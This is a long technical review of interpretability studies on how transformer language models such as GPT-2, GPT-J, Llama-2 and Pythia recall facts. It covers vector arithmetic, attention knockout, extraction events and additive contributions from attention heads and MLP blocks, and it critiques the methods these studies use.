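Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, measured how well such sums work inside Llama-2-7b. They took the vectors for Athens, Greece and China from the same layer, computed Athens − Greece + China, and found the nearest vector among the words in the task. This gave the right capital 47 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time when they first multiplied the vectors by the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. The country–capital relation therefore behaves like addition, but mainly in a subspace that holds meaning, and other information in the stream interferes. On their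 project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the difference Athens − Greece, after this transformation, may be the same vector that the GPT-2 MLP blocks write.

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical account of how training could lead to this. It proves that a simplified transformer, trained by gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences, learns a vector for the task and adds it to the subject's vector. When trained on bare pairs of subjects and answers, the same network memorizes irrelevant features instead. The paper limits its claim to some tasks with single-token answers.

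Addition does not suit every relation. The three tasks that Merullo and colleagues tested are roughly one-to-one, with a different answer for nearly every subject. If x₁ + o = y and x₂ + o = y, then x₁ and x₂ are the same vector, so adding the same vector can't take two different athletes exactly to "basketball". Approximate addition could still work, because a model only has to rank the right token first, but Feucht and colleagues point to many-to-one relations when explaining why several of their tasks failed.

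The transplant depended on choices the researchers made by hand for GPT-2 Medium. It seemed to need several layers at once. This suggests that the unmodified model also shifts from country to capital over several layers, and that the jump at layer 19 appears partly because only the top token is listed. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the procedure worked well for capitalization but had weaker effects on capital cities and past tenses. GPT-J does respond to a country-to-capital vector obtained by another method. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the model continued "A couple years ago I visited Belarus, and I was" with "surprised to see that the country was still using" old typewriters. Adding the vector changed the continuation to "in Minsk".

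### Recalled answers and copied answers

If the later MLP blocks retrieve facts, they should matter less when the answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues tested this by making two versions of each question. For capitals, one version began with sentences that stated the answer. For colours, the versions differed by one character in the answer to a solved example. If that answer was "Silver", the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", but if it was "silver", the model could copy "brown" from the prompt. The researchers then removed MLP blocks from the top of the network downwards, one sixth at a time.

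Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 MLP blocks lowered accuracy by 17 points on the copying version of the colour task and by 73 points, to 1 percent, on the version that required a capital letter. The other models, including the GPT-2 family, showed a similar gap. Decoding results are consistent with this. When the prompt states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" is the top token in GPT-2 Medium from layer 16, and "Poland" never ranks first.

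The removal test shows that recall depends on the later MLP blocks much more than copying does, but not that those blocks supply the answer, because removing a third of a model's MLP blocks also changes the input to the remaining attention blocks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), published a few months later by the same three researchers, gives a different account of capitals. It uses path patching, which replaces a component's output along selected routes only, on prompts such as "The capital of France is", and finds that most of the components that write directly to the logits are attention heads. Seven heads, in layers 14 to 21, attend to the country and promote the capital, while MLP blocks in earlier layers build up the vector at the country's position. This fits the wider finding that attention usually supplies the answer, and it suggests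 that the switch in the layer-19 MLP is one route among several.

### Heads that carry the country

Lv and colleagues found signs of both routes in GPT-2 small. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", to get 225 prompts without solved examples. Decoding the stream gave the familiar sequence, in which the country became prominent at layer 9, with a probability of up to 50 percent, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

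To find where the country came from, they used path patching on each attention head. They replaced the head's output at the last position with its average over the prompts, which obscures the country's identity, and measured how far the capital's centred logit dropped. L9H8 (head 8 of layer 9) and L10H0 contributed most to the capital's logit. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly their outputs align with the country's unembedding row, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

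L9H8 also does some of the recall itself. When Lv and colleagues took the stream at the country's position, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what this head writes, and decoded the result, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when the country's initial embedding was used instead of the stream. The head was inactive when the task was to name the company behind a product, such as Apple for the iPhone. L10H0 doesn't map countries to capitals but was active in both tasks.

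Patching provides good evidence that these two heads matter. The paper's claim that they carry the country name relies on decoding and attention patterns. Since the output of L9H8 contains some capitals as well as the country, the drop after patching can't show which of the two the rest of the network used.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, reduce the capital's final score in the same test, but decoding their outputs suggests that they mainly lower the country's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of L10H7, explains why they would lower it. Both heads reduce the score of a word that the model is about to predict and that has already appeared in the text. If researchers remove L10H7, the word keeps its high score and L11H10 compensates by suppressing it more strongly.

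### A regression on the MLP output

Because the capital overtakes the country during the MLP of layer 10, one would expect that block's output to decode as capitals. Lv and colleagues found that it gives both the country and the capital a probability of about zero. The output is nearly at right angles to both unembedding rows, with a cosine of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular.)

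To see what the block was doing, they approximated its output as a weighted sum of the vectors it had just received:

m ≈ b + w_0 a_0 + … + w_11 a_11 + w_r r

The vectors a_0 to a_11 are the outputs of the layer's 12 attention heads, and r is the stream as it entered the layer. Each of these vectors is multiplied by a single number, its weight. The intercept b is a vector that holds whatever the weighted sum can't express. Lv and colleagues fitted the weights and intercept separately for each layer by minimizing the squared error, using the same values for all 225 prompts.

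A positive weight means that the MLP adds to a head's output, and a negative weight means that it removes some of it. L9H8 has the highest weight of any head at layer 9, and the paper concludes that the MLP makes this head's output stand out. But the weight is only 0.08, so the MLP increases that output by 8 percent. The weight with the largest magnitude is −0.64, for head 11, so the MLP removes a much larger share of that head's output than it adds to L9H8's.

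For layer 10, Lv and colleagues projected b onto the plane containing the unembedding rows for the country and the capital, then compared the projection with the direction from the country to the capital. The cosine was 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the whole MLP output. They conclude that the block applies the function by adding a component that turns the residual stream away from the country and towards the capital.

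They checked the regression in three ways. First, they ran four-fold cross-validation, which fits the weights on three quarters of the prompts and tests them on the rest. The weights were mostly stable. Next, they replaced every MLP output in the model with its approximation. The capital's average logit was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions was 0.21. Finally, they reported errors of 0.4 to 1.7 percent of the output's length. They computed these by dividing the root mean squared error by the length of the whole vector. If the mean is taken over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, the error vector is about 28 times longer than the root mean squared error, or 10 to 47 percent of the output's length.

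These checks show that the approximation preserves the model's behaviour on these prompts fairly well, but not that the division into heads and intercept matches separate steps in the computation. All the prompts ask for a capital in similar words, so a constant vector can reproduce much of the output whatever the block is doing. The cosine of 0.946 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares directions in a two-dimensional plane, where about one random vector in ten would score as high for any one country.

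Lv and colleagues treat the near-zero probabilities as a false negative of the logit lens and advise caution in decoding the outputs of single blocks. The problem lies more in the choice of score. Projecting a vector onto the plane leaves its dot products with the two rows unchanged, so the sign of the cosine shows whether the vector raises the capital's logit relative to the country's. An analyst can compute this logit difference directly from the MLP output.

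The results for other models vary:

| Model | Layer | Cosine of the intercept with the country-to-capital direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 Large | 27 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 0.772 |

In GPT-2 Large, the capital first scores slightly higher than the country at layer 22. Lv and colleagues locate function application at layer 27, where the country's probability drops sharply and the intercept fits best, so the high cosine there partly reflects how they chose the layer. Meta's OPT-1.3B does not fit the pattern on a prompt about England. The intercept of its layer-20 MLP has a cosine of 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not", but only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London".

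Despite these weaknesses, the regression and the transplant each yield a vector that doesn't depend on the country and that moves the stream from countries towards capitals.

### Suppression in the final layer

Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the capital's probability drops steeply at the end, whereas the three-stage account says that little happens after the answer reaches first place. The probability also dropped, though less, when they put one or two solved examples in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues missed the drop because they plotted ranks, and a word can stay first while losing much of its probability.

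The attention and MLP blocks of layer 11 both contribute to the capital's low final probability. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and several of them write common tokens such as "the", "and" or a comma. When the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the last position, the capital's probability after the attention block rose from 13.41 to 31.68 percent. They then subtracted the intercept their regression had found for the MLP. The final probability of the capital was 5.53 percent in the unmodified model, 15.51 percent with the attention change, and 25.93 percent with both changes.

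The evidence that the last layer lowers the capital's probability comes from interventions, but the explanation is less certain. Lv and colleagues propose that the layer reduces overconfidence, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's intercept has a cosine of 0.933 with the average unembedding row weighted by word frequency, so it moves every prediction towards common words. The researchers call this explanation anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family. They didn't show that the layer specifically suppresses correct answers, and a push towards common words would lower a wrong capital's probability too. The capital is also not the only reasonable continuation. Without solved examples, GPT-2 small tends to write "not" after "The capital of X is", which can begin a true sentence.

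Other work supports the idea that final layers regulate confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found two kinds of last-layer neuron that do so. Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the general distribution of words. Entropy neurons, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* had already described, lengthen the stream vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so the final normalization shrinks the logits. As the overconfidence explanation predicts, neurons that lower confidence made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that token-suppressing neurons are densest in the final layers of every model it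 examined.

The components that suppress the correct answer differ between models. In Llama-2-7B, Lv and colleagues found that the last layer's attention heads promote the capital on balance, while the MLP still suppresses it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar effect when models count the letters in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads lower the probability of the correct count by about 9 percentage points and the final MLP lowers it by about 8. In a LLaMA model, the MLP lowers it by 7.5 points and the heads by only 0.2.

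The suppression also affects how to read the transplant experiment. In GPT-2 Medium, the intercept of the final MLP points from the capital towards the average word, with a cosine of 0.976. Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of that MLP and the five before it, then compared the result with the unmodified model. Some of the rise from about 10th place to 3rd may therefore come from removing the suppression. They could have measured this effect by putting an unrelated vector in the same six layers.

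## How attention takes the answer from the subject in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Capital cities are unusually tidy facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used a wider mix of questions, such as who owns a company, where an organization has its headquarters and what field a scholar works in. They concluded that early MLP blocks gather facts about the subject at the last subject position, and that attention blocks in the upper layers usually carry the answer from there to the last position.

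The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 (48 layers), and GPT-J (28 layers) on questions from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. As usual, they scored only the answer's first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". GPT-J runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so its MLP blocks cannot respond to the attention output from the same layer.

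### Cutting the routes to the last position

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find out which positions a prediction relies on. In each attention head, the weight that position r gives to position c is

A_rc = exp(s_rc) / Σ_k exp(s_rk)

where s_rc is a score that the head computes from the vectors at the two positions, and the sum runs over r and all earlier positions. To stop r from attending to c, the researchers replaced s_rc with −∞ in every head of a layer, which makes the weight zero. The remaining weights still sum to 1, so they grow, a side effect that *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) also notes. If the subject had 40 percent of a head's attention, blocking it multiplies every other weight by about 1.67. A knockout therefore removes one source of information and amplifies the others.

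The researchers blocked the last position from attending to one group of positions at a time, over windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other earlier positions, which they treated as the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

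The last token of the subject's name matters more than the earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL, when the researchers blocked every subject position except the last, the model usually still made the same prediction. When they left only an earlier subject position open, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

Blocking the first token of a prompt lowers the answer's probability substantially, whatever that token is, so some of the measured drops have little to do with facts. With the first position left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent instead of 60. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to under 5. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained, and they also appeared with other window sizes, except for a single-layer window in GPT-2 XL. There, blocking the relation had no clear effect,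 perhaps because several layers pass on the relation.

Knockout also misses indirect routes. If the word after the subject has already picked up information about the subject, the last position can get it from there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block a range of layers to reduce it. They add that a connection is still critical if cutting it harms the prediction despite the leakage. It is less safe to conclude that a connection is unimportant because cutting it does little harm. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, blocking direct attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8 to 53.2 percent, because other tokens relayed the question.

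A gradient analysis in the 2023 paper supports this order, with the relation first and the subject second. The analysis estimates how much the vector at each position and layer contributes to the answer's logit. The relation mattered in the first few layers, and the subject mattered until about two thirds of the way up the model.

In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found an early relation signal by swapping component outputs between prompts. The first MLP block at the last position was sensitive to which relation the prompt used, while the attention block of layer 9 responded mainly to the subject. That MLP block ranked only 11th among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks by direct contribution, so decoding alone would have revealed little about its role.

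Other models fit the order less well. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the knockout in several multilingual models. The subject again mattered most in later layers. The other positions mattered early and again late in EuroLLM, while in XGLM they mattered most early but remained important to the end. "Everything except the subject" is also a loose definition of the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used a narrower one and found that relation and subject information both reached the last position in layers 10 to 20. The evidence that the last position receives both kinds of information is therefore stronger than the evidence that they arrive in a fixed order.

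### What gathers at the subject's last token

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last subject position to see what information attention might carry to the prompt's last position. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 included "Jr", "senior" and "Architects", and by layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

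They then scored such lists automatically. For each subject s, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, split them into tokens, and removed common words and very short tokens. The remaining set, A_s, stands in for everything related to the subject. If T is the set of the stream's top 50 tokens at some layer and position,

attributes rate = |T ∩ A_s| / |T|

For the GPT-2 XL questions, A_s contained about 1,150 tokens on average, so 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would have a rate of about 2 percent. At the last subject position, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first subject position, the position after the subject and the last position of the prompt.

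The token embeddings supply only part of this. Even the best-scoring token embedding in a subject's name averaged only 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. The mean of all the name's token embeddings scored 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J.

The researchers compared the two kinds of block by setting either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject position to zero for ten consecutive layers, then measuring the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. The paper calls the build-up of attributes at this position subject enrichment. Some individual value vectors also promote words related to the subject. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one of the strongest vectors in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer". The researchers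 picked such examples by hand and did not count how common they are.

The attributes rate is a rough measure because it counts any word in the collected paragraphs, whether or not the word states a fact about the subject. Zeroing ten MLP outputs is also a drastic change, which could make the lens readings worse even if some of the facts remain. The relative contributions of attention and MLP blocks may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more than the MLP blocks at this position.

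Geva and colleagues also note that the logit lens is less accurate in early layers, so a rising attributes rate could mean that the facts become easier to decode, not that the model is adding them. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the timing without decoding. They took the vectors at the subject's positions after some layer and copied them into all later layers, so that the subject received no further processing. Over 2,000 CounterFact questions per model, the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The last position still depended on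 those vectors afterwards, because over 99 percent of the answers failed when the researchers replaced them with another subject's from that point on.

These are newer models, so the layer numbers do not transfer to GPT-2 XL. But if GPT-2 XL is similar, much of the late rise in its attributes rate comes from the stream becoming more readable after the model has already retrieved what it needs for the question. The same study found that for about 80 percent of questions in each model, a second set of layers, usually deeper, could also produce the answer from the subject's embedding.

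### Extraction events

By the time the last position reads the subject, the subject's vector contains many attributes, and the question needs one of them. Geva and colleagues proposed that what attention brings over is already the answer. Let t* be the token that the model finally predicts, and let a_l be the attention output of layer l at the last position. An extraction event occurs at layer l if

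argmax_t (w_t · a_l) = t*

where w_t is the unembedding row of token t. In words, the attention output decoded by itself has the model's answer as its top token. The test for MLP blocks is the same, with m_l in place of a_l. The paper's formula leaves out the final normalization.

In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output passed this test in 68.2 percent of the questions, and at least one MLP output did in 31.3 percent. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7 and 41 percent. In the GPT-2 XL questions where at least one attention output passed, about three did on average. The corresponding average for MLP outputs was just over one. The attention outputs that passed were in the upper layers, where blocking the subject did the most damage.

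Some of the MLP events may pass on an answer that attention had already extracted. The paper reports that an attention event came before the MLP event in 17.4 percent of cases, and that another 10.2 percent had an MLP event but no attention event. If these are shares of all questions, about 22 percent of questions had no extraction event of either kind; if they are shares of the questions with MLP events, about 29 percent had none. Either way, GPT-2 XL answered a substantial minority of the questions correctly even though the answer was not the top-ranked token in any single block's output.

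The researchers then repeated the test while blocking the last position from attending to various positions. The table gives the share of questions with at least one attention event.

| Positions blocked | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All except the last subject position and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| The last position | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| The last subject position | 37.7% | 41.1% |
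| All except the last position | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All subject positions | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All except the last subject position | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| All except the first position | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the subject removes more than half of the events in both models, which is good evidence that attention gets much of the answer from the subject. The paper also concludes that the critical information is mainly at the last subject position and the last position, because leaving only those two open preserves more events than blocking the whole subject or the whole relation. This comparison holds in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J, where leaving only those two open gives 34.8 percent and blocking all the non-subject positions gives 45.6 percent, so other positions evidently contribute in GPT-J too.

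When attention to every position except the last is blocked, an attention block can read only the vector at its own position. The answer was still the top-ranked token in the block's decoded output for a third of the GPT-2 XL questions, so whatever produced it was already in that vector. That information may have arrived through other layers, or the relation alone may have been enough for a good guess. An extraction event therefore doesn't prove that the block fetched the answer from the subject at that layer.

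Geva and colleagues also checked whether attention was copying an answer that already ranked first at the subject. Across extraction events, the answer's average rank in the residual stream at the subject was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output, so the attention block had singled it out from many other tokens. The paper gives no median, and a few answers ranked in the tens of thousands would raise the average a lot. Even a rank of 1,000 is in the top 2 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the answer was usually already somewhat prominent at the subject.

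Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers fed later attention blocks the subject's vectors from an early layer (the embeddings, or layers 1, 5, 10 or 20), the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. Using early vectors from the other positions lowered the rate less, though it was only 5 percent with the embeddings. With the vectors from layer 1 it was 59 percent, so most of the necessary processing at those positions happens in the first layer.

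### Facts in the weights of attention heads

If attention turns a vector full of attributes into one answer, the heads' own weights may contain part of the fact. A head multiplies each vector it attends to by a fixed matrix, W_VO, and adds the result to the stream in proportion to the attention weight. With the token embeddings as the rows of a matrix E, one can compute

G = E · W_VO · Eᵀ

The entry in row t and column u measures how strongly the head would promote token u if it attended to the bare embedding of token t. As with value vectors, computing these entries requires no prompt. For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer's entry was among the ten highest in any subject token's row.

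They found such a head for 30.2 percent of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10 percent of the questions, and their matrices contain hundreds of associations. One head in layer 36 links "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". The head in GPT-2 small that maps countries to capitals seems to be the same kind.

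The check uses raw embeddings, while a real head reads vectors that many earlier blocks have changed, so the check may miss mappings that work only on an enriched subject. It can also count mappings that are hardly facts about the subject. For example, a head in layer 44 promotes "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam" when it attends to "van". The check counts this as a mapping from Philippus van Limborch to Amsterdam, although the head would promote Amsterdam for anyone with "van" in their name.

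### Attention or MLP blocks

Merullo and colleagues took the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" after an MLP block in GPT-2 Medium as evidence that MLP blocks supply the answer. They wrote that it was unclear how their mechanism interacts with the one in the 2023 study. Both results can be correct, because the two studies used different models and questions and measured different things.

The measurement alone could produce the disagreement. Merullo and colleagues looked for the block after which the stream's top token changes. An extraction event depends on the top token of one output by itself. Here is an invented layer in which the two tests give opposite results:

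| | Poland | Warsaw | city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention output | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Stream after attention | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| MLP output | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Stream after the MLP | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The top token in the attention output is "Warsaw", so it counts as an extraction event, but "Poland" still leads in the residual stream. The top token in the MLP output is "city", so it does not count as one, but adding this output moves "Warsaw" into first place in the stream. Attention adds more than the MLP to the logit for "Warsaw", but the MLP adds more to its lead over "Poland". Measuring how much each block contributed requires their direct contributions to the logits, because the top tokens in the outputs and the stream do not show it.

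The extraction test is probably harder for MLP blocks to pass than for attention blocks, because common words so often top an MLP output. The layer-10 MLP in GPT-2 small that Lv and colleagues studied would never count as an extraction event, although the capital overtakes the country there. The figures of 68.2 and 31.3 percent therefore show that the answer tops attention outputs more often, but not that attention contributes twice as much to it.

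*InversionView* (2024) makes a different objection, about attention. The 2023 study decoded the output of a whole attention block, which is the sum of many heads. The answer can be the top token decoded from that sum even if no head uses the relation to pick it out of the subject's attributes. Heads that attended to the subject tended to pass on its most important attribute, which need not be the one the question asks for. One head might promote several facts about the subject and another several possible answers to the question, and the correct answer would rank first because both promote it. Chughtai and colleagues argue that this kind of addition is the main mechanism.

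The type of question also matters. Merullo and colleagues tried six further tasks on GPT-2 Medium. In the three where several subjects can share an answer, such as naming a person's nationality, the subject never became prominent at the last position before the answer appeared. The model still got 73.2 percent of the nationalities right, so it must have another way of answering such questions. CounterFact contains many relations of this type. Merullo and colleagues suggest an untested way to reconcile the two accounts. When the model hasn't enriched the subject, attention may copy its bare name to the last position, and a later MLP block then has to turn the name into the answer.

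The transformer architecture does not determine whether attention or an MLP selects the attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives mathematical constructions of small transformers that pick the right attribute for each relation. In one, an MLP makes the selection and attention only averages the subject and relation tokens. Another has no MLP and uses a separate attention head for each relation.

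Trained models seem to use both attention and MLP blocks to extract the answer. Fierro and colleagues counted extraction events in XGLM and EuroLLM and found that MLP blocks were prominent. For most languages, these blocks produced the answer even where no earlier attention block had. On English questions, attention dominated, as in GPT-2 XL. Using causal tracing, they also found strong effects from both kinds of block at the last position just before the final layers, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 XL had found such effects only for attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that both mattered at the last position, from the middle layers on, in every language model it tested.

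The two roles are easiest to separate in questions whose answer depends on a date. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Using attention knockout, they found that the year affects the answer both by changing the vector at the subject, which the last position later attends to, and through direct attention from the last position to the year.

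Changing the relation in a prompt shifted attention to the subject from some heads to others, in every layer and far more than changing the year did. When the researchers removed what the most relation-sensitive heads carried over from the last subject position, the model's top token changed in 52 to 67 percent of prompts, compared with 8 to 12 percent for randomly chosen heads with similar contributions. This fits the 2023 paper's idea that the last position uses the relation to query the subject, but it doesn't rule out that the heads' outputs also add up.

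On the direct route, attention brings over information that the MLP blocks must then turn into an answer. Niwa and colleagues took what attention reads from "2010" and added it to a run with a different year. This restored 37 to 49 percent of the logit difference between the two years' answers, but at most 1 percent when they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed. Based on direct contributions, this conversion happens in the upper layers.

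The effects of the two routes add up almost exactly to their combined effect, and each route's share depends on the relation. Across the four models, the route through the subject accounted for 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for questions about the office a person holds, and 20 to 46 percent for questions about an athlete's team.

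## Partial contributions that add up to the answer in Pythia

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J answer many questions correctly even though no single attention or MLP output has the answer as its top token. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model adds up several contributions, each of which favours the answer along with many wrong words. Most of their evidence comes from Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model.

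A transformer's logits are always a sum, so additive recall needs a narrower definition. Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions. Several components must each raise the answer's centred logit. They must favour clearly different sets of words, which rules out near-copies that only make the model more confident. Their sum must favour the answer even if some of them, decoded alone, rank another word first.

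They illustrate this with a network that recognizes multiples of 6. One part adds 1 to the logit of "true" for even numbers, another part adds 1 for multiples of 3, and "false" has a fixed logit of 1.5. Only multiples of 6 raise the logit of "true" to 2, above that of "false", although neither part tests for multiples of 6.

### Words that fit the subject and words that fit the relation

For a question with subject s and relation r, Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of words:

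S = {a : (s, r′, a) is a fact for some relation r′}

R = {a : (s′, r, a) is a fact for some subject s′}

S contains facts about the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the question, and R contains possible answers to the question for any subject. If the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in, S includes "Paris" and "iron", R includes "China" and "Sudan", and both include "France". The researchers had GPT-4 list candidates for each set and then filtered the lists by hand, so the sets are incomplete.

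Words from both sets rank high in the model's final prediction. For the Eiffel Tower question, "France" comes first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third, though "Paris" might rank high only because it is so closely tied to "France". Words less closely related to the answer also rank high. When the prompt asks for Stephen Hawking's university, for example, "CBE", a British honour, ranks 31st in the whole vocabulary.

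### Splitting a head's output by source token

To find out whether a contribution comes from the subject or the relation, Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its direct contribution to token t splits into one part for each source position k:

A_k · w_t · (γ ⊙ (x̂_k W_VO)) / s

A_k is the attention weight from the last position to position k, x̂_k is the normalized stream vector the head reads there, and W_VO is the head's fixed matrix. The other symbols are the same as in the earlier formula for direct contributions, where s is the scale of the final normalization. With s fixed and biases ignored, the parts add up to the head's whole contribution. The subject's share is the sum of the parts for all its tokens, and the relation's share is computed the same way.

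In head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15), when the prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the subject tokens contribute 0.40 to the logit for "basketball" and 0.35 to "football". The relation tokens contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The head's total is 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games". Most of the total for "basketball" comes from the relation tokens, but without the subject tokens "games" would rank higher.

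The split shows which position a head read from, but not where the information started. By the time L22H15 reads the word "sport", earlier heads may have copied facts about Jordan there. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject. The answer then ranked lower in the relation tokens' share in 11 of 18 combinations of head and prompt, and higher in three. Some subject information had therefore leaked into the relation tokens. The researchers warn that the split could mislead more in longer prompts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens.

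### Three kinds of head, and the MLP blocks

Chughtai and colleagues classified heads separately for each relation, so the same head can fall into different classes for different relations. They averaged a head's contribution to the correct answer over all prompts with that relation, then compared the shares from the subject and relation tokens. A head is a subject head if the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. The researchers call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

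**Subject heads** read facts from the enriched vector at the subject. Because they attend almost entirely to the subject, one can estimate what they would write by applying their fixed matrix to the vector at the last subject position and decoding the result. L21H9 gives "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. These heads can be wrong. For example, L16H12, which handles countries, ranks "Swedish" above "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

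Subject heads also promote facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit of "basketball". L22H17 attends strongly to the names of basketball players whatever the question. This is evidence against the idea that the last position always uses the relation to select the right fact from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases where a head behaves that way, all related to countries. L17H2, for instance, attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city.

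**Relation heads** promote many possible answers and hardly respond to the subject. For a prompt about England's capital, the strongest relation head ranks "city" and "cities" highest, "London" eighth and "Paris" 25th. Some relation heads, such as L13H31, work for several relations, in this case both sports and countries.

**Mixed heads**, such as L22H15 and L23H22, do both jobs at once. For the Colosseum's country, L23H22 ranks "Italy" first in both the subject's and the relation's share.

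**MLP blocks** at the last position behave much like relation heads. When the researchers summed the outputs of all the blocks for the question about England's capital and decoded the result, "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham" ranked highest and "Warsaw" ranked 32nd, but "London" was not in the top 50. The sum resembles the country-independent vectors that Merullo and colleagues and Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 models.

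Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the answer's centred logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP blocks 30 percent. These figures exclude several components that suppress the answer, so they cover only the positive contributions.

### An answer that no component ranks first

An invented model for the capital of Poland shows how such contributions combine. It has three components, and these are their direct contributions to four tokens:

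| Component | Warsaw | Polish | Paris | city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +3 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | +2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| MLP block | +2 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Total | +7 | +4 | +5 | +5 |

The subject head ranks "Polish" first, the relation head "city" and the MLP block "Paris". "Warsaw" has the highest total because all three raise it, while each of the other words gets most of its support from one component. If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, the softmax would give "Warsaw" 26, 10 and 24 percent from the three outputs separately and 76 percent from their sum. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the wrong words do little harm because the softmax exaggerates differences, so a moderate lead in the sum is enough to make the right answer much more likely than the others.

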